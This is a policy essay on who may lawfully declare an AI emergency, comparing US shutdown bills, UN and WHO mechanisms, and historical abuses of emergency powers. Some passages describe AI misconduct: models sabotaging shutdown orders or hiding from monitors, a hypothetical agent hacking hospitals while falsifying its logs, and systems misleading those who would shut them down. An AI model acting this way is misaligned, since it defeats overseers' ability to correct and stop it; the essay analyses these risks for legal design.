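In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996), one of the seven judges who voted against that paragraph objected that the Court should have answered the question one way or the other. He described a conflict between a state's need to defend itself and the need not to endanger humanity's survival, and asked which should give way. In his framing, humanity's survival limits what a state may do to defend itself. An AI emergency would often pose the same conflict, since a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival's AI programme.

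Shahabuddeen also worried that if the Court left open the possibility that nuclear weapons are sometimes lawful, people could infer that each state may decide for itself when they are.

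## Who may declare an AI emergency

The German jurist Carl Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) by defining the sovereign as "he who decides on the exception". He used "exception" to mean a danger so grave that the state sets aside its ordinary law to survive. The last premise of the override argument requires that someone with legitimate authority declare the emergency. Schmitt's definition may make that requirement meaningless, because if deciding on the exception makes someone sovereign, there is no higher law by which to show that the wrong person decided.

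Schmitt reasoned that lawmakers cannot describe emergencies in advance, so a constitution can at most name the person who will decide whether an emergency exists and what to do about it. He thought liberal constitutions divided this decision among several bodies and only avoided the question of who would prevail when those bodies disagreed. AI seems to support his claim about lawmakers, since the members of Congress who wrote America's emergency laws in the 1970s could hardly have described a runaway language model.

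But a constitution can divide the decision and still make sure that somebody takes it. Its drafters can specify who must agree to an emergency even if they cannot foresee every attack. In Germany today, the government must ask parliament to declare a "state of defence". The declaration needs two-thirds of the votes in the Bundestag and the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states. If parliament cannot meet, a committee drawn from both chambers decides instead. If an armed attack begins before anyone can decide, the constitution dates the emergency from the start of the attack. The Constitutional Court keeps its powers throughout.

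As Schmitt might point out, a chancellor with a loyal army could ignore all this, but being able to seize power does not give him the right to use it. The Greek colonels declared a state of emergency in 1967, but the European Commission of Human Rights still rejected their claim that one existed.

The New Republic essay that defends a presidential AI emergency comes close to Schmitt's view. It argues that if the Supreme Court ruled the president's measures illegal, he could ignore the ruling "in a true emergency", as Abraham Lincoln defied Chief Justice Taney over habeas corpus in 1861. But the president and the judges might disagree about whether the emergency was a true one. Lincoln also asked Congress to approve what he had done, and in 1863 it passed a law authorising him to suspend habeas corpus.

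### Three tests for a declarer

A declarer should have access to the evidence, no stake in the outcome, and accountability to the people whose rights the declaration would affect.

Access to the evidence means being able to examine the model, its logs and its safety test results, with help from people who understand them. Someone who declares an emergency based on a summary from the developer or a rival is mostly repeating somebody else's judgement.

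A stake in AI can bias someone for or against declaring an emergency. A company has reason to deny that its own model is dangerous and to exaggerate the danger of a competitor's. A government that wants to win an AI race has the same motives.

Accountability means the people harmed by an emergency declaration can demand reasons for it, challenge it and eventually remove whoever made it. Citizens can do this through courts and elections, but a foreign patient whose hospital loses access to a model usually can't use either.

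The people who know most about a dangerous system tend to be those who built it, and they also have the most to lose from a shutdown. A single body is therefore unlikely to pass all three tests, which is a practical reason to have one body establish the facts, another decide what to do, and a third hold the power to overturn that decision.

### What the president can declare

The National Emergencies Act lets the president declare an emergency but does not define the term. He must publish the declaration, send it to Congress and name the statutes whose powers he intends to use. The declaration therefore gives him only powers that Congress has already created for emergencies. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the president can veto its resolution.

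The US president's emergency powers fit AI awkwardly. The best known come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which applies to threats that arise wholly or substantially outside the United States. A foreign laboratory's model could qualify, but an American company's system that escaped from a data centre in Virginia probably would not. Declaring an emergency also would not let the president hold researchers without access to a court, because the Constitution allows the suspension of habeas corpus only in a rebellion or invasion. That clause appears among the provisions on Congress, which suggests that the power to suspend belongs to Congress rather than the president.

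In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if the executive who uses them does not also control them. The New Republic essay argues that AI differs from steel because steel did not threaten the state's existence. It also proposes a milder measure than seizure, with the government appointing non-voting directors to AI companies' boards to read their documents and report on the risks. The point about mildness is persuasive, since watching a company is much less than taking it over. The point about danger is weaker, because the Court based its ruling on the president's lack of authority, not on the size of the danger.

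National executives have fairly good access to evidence about AI risk. They have intelligence agencies, and in June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). But their own stake in the decision counts against them. The US government, for example, wants better AI than China has.

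Accountability depends on how an executive acts. The president answers to Congress and the voters, but *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath 2026) describes the June order as resting on broad executive discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted in October that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, so it was unclear even which models the framework covered. Companies and citizens cannot easily challenge a finding if they don't know the standard behind it.

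### The June 2026 export controls

The government declared no AI emergency when it took its most forceful action against an AI model so far, a Commerce Department order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all users in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method let the model identify security vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them.

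The department lifted its export controls later that month. The danger may well have been real, but this was a poor way to decide that a danger justifies exceptional measures. The evidence came from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells its own AI models. The public explanation came from Anthropic. Users had no say, and many who lost access were people the order was never meant to affect.

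If the president had declared an emergency, he would have had to publish the declaration and name the statute he was relying on. Acting without a declaration was quicker and left less to challenge. LawAI, a legal research group, objects that officials in such cases scramble to use powers never designed for frontier AI, "with no due process for the affected company". It wants Congress to legislate as soon as possible.

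### Proposals for a shutdown power

Several proposals would set out in advance who may order a shutdown and when. Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released his recommendations on 18 November, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The table compares both with the existing Act.

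| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Review | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | A "national emergency", which the Act does not define | The president | Congress, subject to the president's veto; courts, if someone challenges a measure | In force since 1976 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" has occurred | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | The same secretary, then a federal appeals court | Bill before the House Homeland Security Committee |
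| California's recommendations | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of control, which the developer cannot or will not contain | State officials | Courts, which could suspend the order | Recommendations; the legislature has not passed them |

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power over AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in one way, because the secretary may issue an order only after an incident. Qualifying incidents include a model sabotaging an order to shut it down, hiding its activity from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

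The text also covers much more than catastrophes. Its definition of an incident includes a "loss-of-control scenario", which is any case in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A coding assistant that deleted a customer's files to finish a task sooner might fit that description. Orders must be proportionate, which should protect the assistant's developer from a full shutdown, but the secretary would initially decide what is proportionate.

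The bill excludes incidents during safety tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the intrusion at Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The secretary could argue that breaking into another company's systems fell outside the test, but a court might disagree, and an emergency law should not leave that question open. The bill also covers only systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year, so it could miss a dangerous model from a small company.

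A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime. Disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. These safeguards protect the developer, but a hospital that relies on the model receives only a notice and has no right to petition under the bill. The secretary must explain the order to Congress, but nonpublic information that companies submit is exempt from freedom of information laws. The bill does not specify when an order ends.

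California's plan is more careful on that last point. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that an order would stay in force while courts heard a company's appeal, but UA.News adds that the developer could ask for a temporary injunction, so a judge could suspend the order before deciding the appeal.

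It seems right that an appeal does not automatically restart a model, because a company could then defeat the order just by filing one. It also seems right that a judge can intervene early, since a mistaken order might otherwise do most of its damage before anyone reviewed it. California's voters could also punish a governor who misused the power, but people elsewhere who depended on the same model, such as staff at a clinic in Ohio or Kenya, could not.

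California has no such power yet. Newsom wants the legislature to pass his draft bill within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators return on 7 December. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

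On 19 November three members of the House released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An outline gives no one any legal power. In late November Tam noted in *United States* that none of the congressional proposals for suspending or shutting down dangerous systems had become law.

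### Letting experts raise the alarm

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would divide the decision between an independent verifier and a cabinet secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), each of the largest developers would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time. If the organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary, who could then consider an emergency order.

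Under this scheme, experts would assess the evidence and an official answerable to the president would decide whether to act. Its weakness is that developers would choose the organisations that judge them. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the governor's experts therefore suggested letting the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Assigning them would remove much of the pressure.

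Even fully independent experts should not have the final decision. They can estimate how likely a model is to escape, but shutting it down may leave a hospital without a system it needs, and knowing about AI doesn't entitle anyone to choose between those risks for the public. The FRONTIER Act may still change. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was reworking it and that her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

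### An order that nobody can carry out

An official with the authority to declare an emergency may still be unable to stop an AI system. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, written for a research laboratory at Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally stop an escaped AI system by cutting off its electricity.

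Cutting power from the grid is the last of six steps in their account. The earlier steps are monitoring the system, revoking its passwords, shutting down the model, closing the data centre and forcing network companies to disconnect it. Each step can fail. A developer cannot shut down copies on hardware it does not control, and an operator may refuse to act until a court orders it to. Even after the grid disconnects a data centre, backup power may keep the machines running, as happened in two recent events.

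One example is an AI agent that a mid-sized company has adapted from a licensed model and runs in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals, while sending its operator false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the agent. The Kill Switch Act might not help much, because the company running the agent may earn too little from it to fall under the bill.

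Whoever declares an AI emergency may be relying on logs that the AI has falsified. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could also mislead or persuade the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. The declarer therefore needs a source of information that the AI cannot tamper with, such as a hardware inspection or reports from the organisations under attack.

They deliberately leave aside a civilisational emergency, because officials might then disregard the legal obstacles. That possibility is a good reason to fix the law. If officials have no lawful way to cut the power, a frightened government will probably do it illegally, and may go further than cutting the power. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it.

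### Legislatures, courts and companies

Legislatures do best on accountability, at least to their own voters, and worst on access to evidence. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied organisations complained in a letter to Senate leaders that lawmakers had no meaningful insight into what advanced models can do. According to Lau and colleagues, a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House is meant to assess the causes of incidents and inform Congress's response. It will draw on its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community, so it may depend on the people it is supposed to check.

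A legislature is too slow to respond to a model that is already copying itself. It is better suited to deciding beforehand what counts as an emergency, which measures are available and who may use them, and to reviewing each use afterwards. Legislators have interests of their own, including campaign donations and data-centre jobs in their districts, but a large body with competing interests is harder to capture than a single official.

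Courts are better at checking a declaration of emergency than at making one. Judges usually have no stake in whether a model runs, and they can examine secret evidence, as they did in the Belmarsh case. But they have to wait for someone to bring a case, and the Belmarsh judges were much more willing to reject the detention scheme than to deny that there was an emergency. Courts can act quickly, since a judge can approve a search warrant within hours. Colgan and colleagues think that if companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts.

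AI companies have the best evidence of whether there is an emergency, but they also have the strongest conflict of interest. ARI and its allies accuse them of not being fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The companies' leaders do ask for some outside control. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent safety tests and government authority to block unsafe models, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported. He also wrote that a pause would be "infeasible and undesirable". He may be right, but eleven days earlier he had appeared at the Nasdaq stock exchange ahead of Anthropic's expected share listing, and the company's future shareholders would lose a great deal from a pause.

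A company doesn't need to declare an emergency to stop work on its own model. Anthropic, for example, says it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company's conflict of interest matters most when it decides to continue, or when it asks the government to stop another developer.

### The Security Council

The United Nations Security Council is the only body whose finding of an emergency could legally bind almost every country. Under the UN Charter, it may determine that a situation threatens international peace and then order sanctions or authorise force. Member states have agreed to carry out its decisions, and their obligations under the Charter prevail over those under other treaties.

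The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has not limited the term to military threats. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, although nobody had intended it. In 2004 it required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. The Council could probably make a similar finding about a runaway AI system, and it might require every state to license large data centres.

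The UN Security Council would be very unlikely to declare an AI emergency against the wishes of a leading AI power. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it. A permanent member must abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The United States and China could therefore each block action against their own companies, despite their stake in the outcome, and still agree to act against companies in a country without a veto.

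The Council also depends heavily on what its members choose to tell it. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told it that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Investigators later found that these did not exist. The Council had its own inspectors in Iraq at the time, who could check American claims against what they saw, but it has no equivalent inspectors for AI.

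The Security Council's procedural mistakes can harm individuals, as they did Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a Council committee put him on a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda. Every state had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so through a regulation. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing.

A lower European court held in 2005 that it could barely review the regulation, because the EU was only carrying out the Council's orders. In 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed. It ruled that every EU measure must respect fundamental rights, even one that carries out a Council resolution, though it claimed no power over the resolution itself. The court annulled the regulation as applied to Kadi, because the EU had violated his rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. It left the freeze in place for up to three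 months so the EU could correct the procedure.

Critics worried that if every region's courts did this, states would carry out only the Council decisions that their judges liked. But the ruling also put pressure on the Council, which created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests to be taken off the list and removed Kadi's name in 2012. If the Council ordered states to freeze the assets of named AI researchers or stop them from travelling, judges in Europe could demand evidence and a hearing before letting the EU enforce the order. People in countries without independent courts would have no comparable protection.

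### The World Health Organization's declarations

The World Health Organization (WHO) offers a different model, in which whoever declares an emergency has expertise but very little power. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general must first consult a committee of independent experts and the country where the event is taking place.

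The experts advise the director-general, who makes the decision. In July 2022, nine members opposed declaring mpox an emergency and six were in favour, but the director-general declared one anyway. He took responsibility for the choice, and the experts' disagreement was public. Public disagreement of this kind helps governments judge how much confidence to have in the finding.

When the WHO declares a worldwide emergency, it issues recommendations that governments may ignore, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Under the International Health Regulations, a government that goes further than the WHO advises must still choose measures no more restrictive than the reasonable alternatives, and all measures must respect human rights. A declaration therefore gives no one new authority to detain people.

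An AI version would do fairly well on all three tests. Its experts could work for neither governments nor companies, and every member state could help elect its head. Its greatest difficulty would be getting evidence. Doctors anywhere can test patients for a virus, but most signs of a dangerous AI system would be inside a company's computers, so the body would need a right to inspect them. The body could also be too weak. If a state refused to switch off a system that was about to escape, a recommendation might change nothing. That is a reason to connect the experts' findings to national shutdown laws, and perhaps to the Security Council, rather than let the experts issue commands.

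### Whether a few AI powers can bind everyone else

Suppose that the United States, China and a few allies agree that superintelligence threatens humanity, declare a global emergency and order every country to stop advanced AI work. Their governments would have most of the relevant evidence, but they would also have an enormous stake in the decision because a freeze would preserve their lead. People in the other countries could not vote them out.

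A coalition of states that declared an AI emergency would legally bind only its own members, because a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, recognised five nuclear powers and required its other members to renounce nuclear weapons, but it did not bind India, which refused to sign. Security Council decisions can bind countries that have no vote on them, because those countries accepted the Council's authority when they joined the United Nations. A coalition that wants to bind other states therefore has to go through the Council or persuade those states to sign a treaty.

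An advocate of the coalition could say that a country that builds superintelligence without the consent of those it endangers can hardly object when they stop it without its consent. This is a good argument on behalf of people who are in danger, just as we don't need a reckless driver's consent to take away his keys. But the leading AI powers' own companies already impose the same kind of risk on Kenya and Peru without those countries' consent. If that is a wrong serious enough to justify coercion, the coalition should begin by stopping its own members' companies.

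Even if a coalition may act against a dangerous AI project without the host country's consent, someone still has to establish that the project is dangerous. The International Court of Justice said in the Danube case that a state is not the sole judge of whether necessity justifies its actions. The same should apply to a coalition, especially when all its members gain from the same finding. The coalition could make its finding more credible by letting inspectors chosen by other countries examine the evidence and by giving people harmed by its measures access to an independent court.

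All of this might take too long in a sudden emergency. But members of the coalition can shut down systems in their own territory under their own laws, cut those systems' connections to the outside world and stop selling advanced chips, without claiming authority over any other country. If a copy of an escaped model is running in a data centre in Brazil, they can warn Brazil's government and show the evidence to it, as Brazil has at least as much reason as they do to want the model switched off.

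## How emergency claims are abused and what restrains them

Emergency powers can do great harm even when the person who invokes them has the authority to do so, so premise 5 of the override argument concerns the dangers of the measure itself. Governments have abused emergency powers in five main ways: making false claims about the danger, taking broader measures than the danger requires, using the powers against opponents or minorities, keeping them after the danger has passed, and writing them into ordinary law.

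### Korematsu and the withheld evidence

In February 1942, about ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the army to exclude anyone it chose from parts of the United States. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the west coast, most of them American citizens, and confined them in camps. Fred Korematsu, who was born in California, refused to leave, and a court convicted him of disobeying the order. In December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three.

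Government lawyers knew part of the army's case was false. General John DeWitt, who ordered the removal, had claimed that people on the coast were signalling to Japanese ships. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated and found no evidence of this. Naval intelligence had reported that only a small minority of Japanese Americans were dangerous and that officials could deal with them individually. Two Justice Department lawyers wanted to warn the Court that the department did not stand behind DeWitt's claims, but their superiors weakened the warning until it meant almost nothing.

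The War Department had also altered DeWitt's report. He originally wrote that nobody could reliably tell loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones, however much time they had. The department changed this to say that there wasn't enough time to tell them apart, which was easier to defend in court. Officials burned copies of the original, but the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found one that had survived, and in 1983 a federal judge overturned Korematsu's conviction.

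Justice Hugo Black, who wrote the Supreme Court's opinion, was famous for defending civil liberties. Ackerman (2004) argues in *The Emergency Constitution* that Black was wrong, but that his vote shows how dangerous the situation looked to reasonable people. A judge reviewing an AI emergency could easily make the same mistake if the government withheld a test result that made the model look less dangerous.

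### Abuses of a real emergency

A government can also abuse a real emergency. *State of Emergency*, a book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, recounts how a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic shortly after Rafael Trujillo became president in 1930. He used it as a pretext to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law on the whole population. These measures went far beyond disaster relief and helped him establish a dictatorship that lasted for decades.

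Turkey's government faced a real coup attempt in July 2016. By March 2019, it had used its emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people accused of plotting the coup, dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs and close 1,500 civil groups, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). So many people are unlikely to have joined a plot that failed overnight.

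Some emergencies don't end. Israel has been under an official state of emergency since its founding in 1948. Ackerman notes that its parliament may declare an emergency for at most a year but can renew it indefinitely by a simple majority.

France declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and lifted it two years later, when a new law let officials keep versions of several emergency powers, including house searches and orders confining people to a particular area. The law was supposed to be temporary, but parliament made those powers permanent in 2021. The International Law Association calls an emergency "institutionalized" when a government lifts its declaration but moves the emergency provisions into ordinary law. This abuse is the hardest to reverse because no declaration remains to challenge. A government can also skip the declaration. In a 2026 comparative study,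 the Israel Democracy Institute says India's systematic use of presidential orders amounts to "undeclared rule by executive decree".

The five abuses often occur together, but they need different remedies. An expiry date might have got Japanese Americans out of the camps sooner, but it would not have exposed DeWitt's false claims. Better evidence of an emergency would have done little for the Turkish teachers and civil servants who lost their jobs, since nobody doubted the coup attempt had happened.

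### States of emergency and democratic decline

Most states of emergency do not lead to dictatorship. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019, and 99 were under one in early May 2020. But democracies decline more often during emergencies than at other times.

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) used expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute to compare 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. It identified 54 episodes in which a democracy declined substantially or collapsed, and found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 per cent, so the exact size of the effect is very uncertain.

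A 75 per cent increase in risk can still be small in absolute terms. If a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, such an increase would raise it to 3.5 per cent. But according to Good Authority, democracy eventually collapsed in 86 per cent of the cases in which a state of emergency coincided with a significant decline.

It is unclear how much of the decline the emergencies caused. Lührmann and Rooney compare a state of emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness but may also make it worse. A president who already plans to weaken the courts has a motive to declare an emergency, and a civil war can produce both a declaration and a decline. The researchers controlled for economic development and inequality, among other factors, but no statistical control can fully capture a president's intentions.

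The effect of an emergency declaration on democracy seems to depend heavily on the reason for it. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) found that declarations over armed conflict or mass protest harmed democracy, those over terrorist attacks had no effect, and those over natural disasters were followed by improvements on most measures. However, researchers writing for the IGCC, a research institute on global conflict at the University of California, found that natural disasters make democratic decline 1.5 times more likely, and mainly blamed emergency measures that are difficult to reverse. Their figure is for the disasters themselves, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a declaration. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorist attacks harm democracy mostly by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding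 politics, rather than through emergency powers.

Natural disasters make it easier to separate cause from selection, because a government can't cause an earthquake in order to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt studied disasters in up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, with up to 1,511 yearly observations. They found that more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers, even after allowing for the number of people each disaster affected. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this pattern.

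However, the pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If using the powers caused deaths, the effect should be stronger after a declaration. Countries that give their leaders such powers may be worse at disaster relief for other reasons. The study is therefore stronger evidence that emergency powers don't visibly save lives than that they cause deaths. Seraphine Maerz and other V-Dem researchers (2020) compared violations of democratic standards during COVID-19 with public health results, and similarly concluded that the violations could not be justified as a way to save lives.

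Records of derogations are not a representative sample of emergencies. In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss examined derogations from human rights treaties between 1976 and 2007. They found that most came from stable democracies and countries whose courts could restrain the executive. They argue that these governments answer to voters and judges, and so want to show that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. A dictator has much less reason to notify anyone. Counting only notified emergencies would therefore make emergency powers look safer than they are.

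None of these studies includes an AI emergency. An emergency declaration after an accidental power failure might resemble one after a flood, when nearly everyone wants the same thing. Detaining researchers who criticise the government's AI programme would be much closer to a crackdown on protest, where the evidence of harm is strongest.

### Triggers and independent findings

A government will find it harder to lie about an emergency if the law defines one in advance. In October 2026 the Cato Institute proposed limiting emergency powers over AI by requiring an objective trigger, legislative approval, a fixed duration and a restricted scope. The proposals mainly concern American state governors, many of whom have powers designed for floods, fires and enemy attacks. State laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and some let a governor suspend regulations, restrict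 movement or take over private property.

Under the first proposal, neither public anxiety nor a company's internal warning would be enough to declare an emergency. Officials would need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps about a specific kind of incident such as an AI system disrupting the power grid. Without that requirement, officials could easily cite public anxiety. The Cato Institute mentions a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent thought it significantly or moderately likely.

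Loosely defined triggers for emergency powers may encourage other abuses. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali found that 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about 13 per cent, were unlawful under the country's own constitution. Declarations made in response to domestic events were more likely to be unlawful where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency.

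AI makes it difficult to choose what should trigger emergency powers. A law that requires a disaster to happen first would be useless against a system whose first disaster kills everyone, but if a forecast is enough, officials can look for a forecaster who agrees with them. A better trigger is a lesser incident that outsiders can verify, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory. Such an incident could justify disconnecting computers immediately, but measures that threatened the rights floor would need further evidence.

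The Cato Institute also proposes that the findings be made by a technical body independent of the company whose system caused the incident. This is a good defence against false claims, and against excessive measures if the body also identifies the computers or people involved. But in Korematsu's case independent findings already existed, and the judges never learned of them. An independent body therefore needs the right to report directly to judges and legislators, as well as access to the model.

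### Separating the declaration from the powers

In the Roman Republic, the person who appointed an emergency ruler could not appoint himself. As Ackerman describes it, the Senate proposed that the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, name a dictator. The consuls would lose power if they did, so they had reason to resist unless the danger was serious. The dictator served for at most six months, depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. Rome appointed about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none stayed beyond the limit.

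This arrangement discourages leaders from inventing an emergency to gain power. Ackerman nevertheless considers it impractical today, since a country lucky enough to have a Churchill should not have to replace him just as a crisis begins. A modern version could leave the president in office but require somebody else to find that an emergency exists. But if an escaped AI model is copying itself every few minutes, people will want the official who sees the problem to act at once, and the other person's finding may have to come after that first decision.

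### Expiry dates and courts

Expiry dates are meant to stop emergencies from lasting too long. The Cato Institute suggests a governor's declaration lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approves it. Each renewal would need a new vote and fresh evidence. During the pandemic, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days without the legislature's consent. The Cato Institute notes that these reforms came only after governors had used the powers, which made the reforms more partisan than necessary.

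Expiry dates on emergency powers are less effective when the danger lasts for decades, because at every renewal the government can truthfully say that superintelligence is still possible. Requiring fresh evidence helps only if the evidence covers the emergency measure as well as the danger. For example, a government that wants to keep monitoring network traffic should have to show what the monitoring has found since the last vote.

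Courts are better placed to stop measures that are too wide or that single out a minority, as British and European judges did in the Belmarsh case. But Ackerman describes a cycle in which judges speak sternly about emergency powers in calm times, permit them in a crisis and regret it afterwards. Korematsu waited almost forty years for a court to clear him. Ackerman thinks this cycle is tolerable only when serious crises are rare. If fear of AI never fades, judges may never come to regret the powers they permitted.

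### Disclosure and compensation

Officials who have detained the wrong people have a reason to hide it, so Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency, along with immediate access to every document. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the governing party would choose one of them. The committees would report to the legislature before each renewal, in secret if necessary. After the emergency, an inquiry led by the opposition would publish its findings within a year.

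Ackerman expects many secrets about terrorism to lose their value quickly, since the location of a police raid matters little a week later. Secrets about AI can last much longer, because a method for getting round a model's safeguards may remain dangerous for as long as anyone has a copy of the model. But a government can withhold the method and still publish how many people it has detained, on what legal grounds and for how long, which are the facts people most need to notice an abuse.

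Ackerman would also pay detainees in full for the time they lose. He argues that justice requires this, and it gives officials a financial reason not to arrest people casually. Congress waited until 1988 to approve compensation for surviving Japanese American detainees, at $20,000 each. Compensation works less well for mass monitoring, because most people never learn that someone has read their messages. It also can't help a patient abroad who has died for lack of medicine.

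### The supermajoritarian escalator

Ackerman's plan centres on a rule that makes an emergency harder to renew the longer it lasts. The executive may act alone for a week if the legislature is in session, or for two weeks if it isn't. A simple majority can then extend the emergency for two or three months. After that, renewals last two months each and need 60 per cent of the votes, then 70, then 80.

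Suppose an AI agent copies itself from a laboratory onto rented computers across the country on 1 March. The president orders cloud companies to let officials scan their customers' traffic for the copies, and detains 30 engineers without charge. The table applies the escalator to the US House of Representatives, assuming all 435 members vote and the first extension lasts two months.

| Date of decision | Emergency would last until | Share needed | Votes needed | Votes that would end it |
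|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 8 March | None; the president acts alone | 0 | – |
| 8 March | 8 May | Majority | 218 | 218 |
| 8 May | 8 July | 60 per cent | 261 | 175 |
| 8 July | 8 September | 70 per cent | 305 | 131 |
| 8 September | 8 November | 80 per cent | 348 | 88 |
| 8 November, then every two months | Next renewal | 80 per cent | 348 | 88 |

In the first week, frightened members would probably approve almost anything. By 8 May, the oversight committee might have found that 25 of the 30 engineers had never worked on the agent. The president would then need votes from the party whose members had discovered the mistake, so he would have good reason to release the 25 before the vote. For this reason, Ackerman expects the escalator to make emergencies milder as well as shorter.

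He also checked whether enough legislators would ever vote no. The Congress that passed the Patriot Act by a huge majority after 11 September 2001 included 115 representatives who sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 80 per cent of the issues it tracked. Their votes would have been more than enough to end the emergency on 8 September in the example.

The president could try to reset the share of votes needed by letting the emergency lapse and declaring another one the next day. To prevent this, Ackerman proposes that the share needed for a new emergency start at the level the old one had reached and fall by one step every two months.

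The escalator is hard to apply to AI because Ackerman designed it for terrorism, which he says does not threaten the existence of established democracies. He assumes that panic will subside and that the country will survive even if the emergency ends a little early. If copies of a lethal AI system were still spreading in September, 88 representatives could end the search for them. That would be less alarming if officials could keep searching under ordinary warrants, and six months should be enough time to pass a law allowing that.

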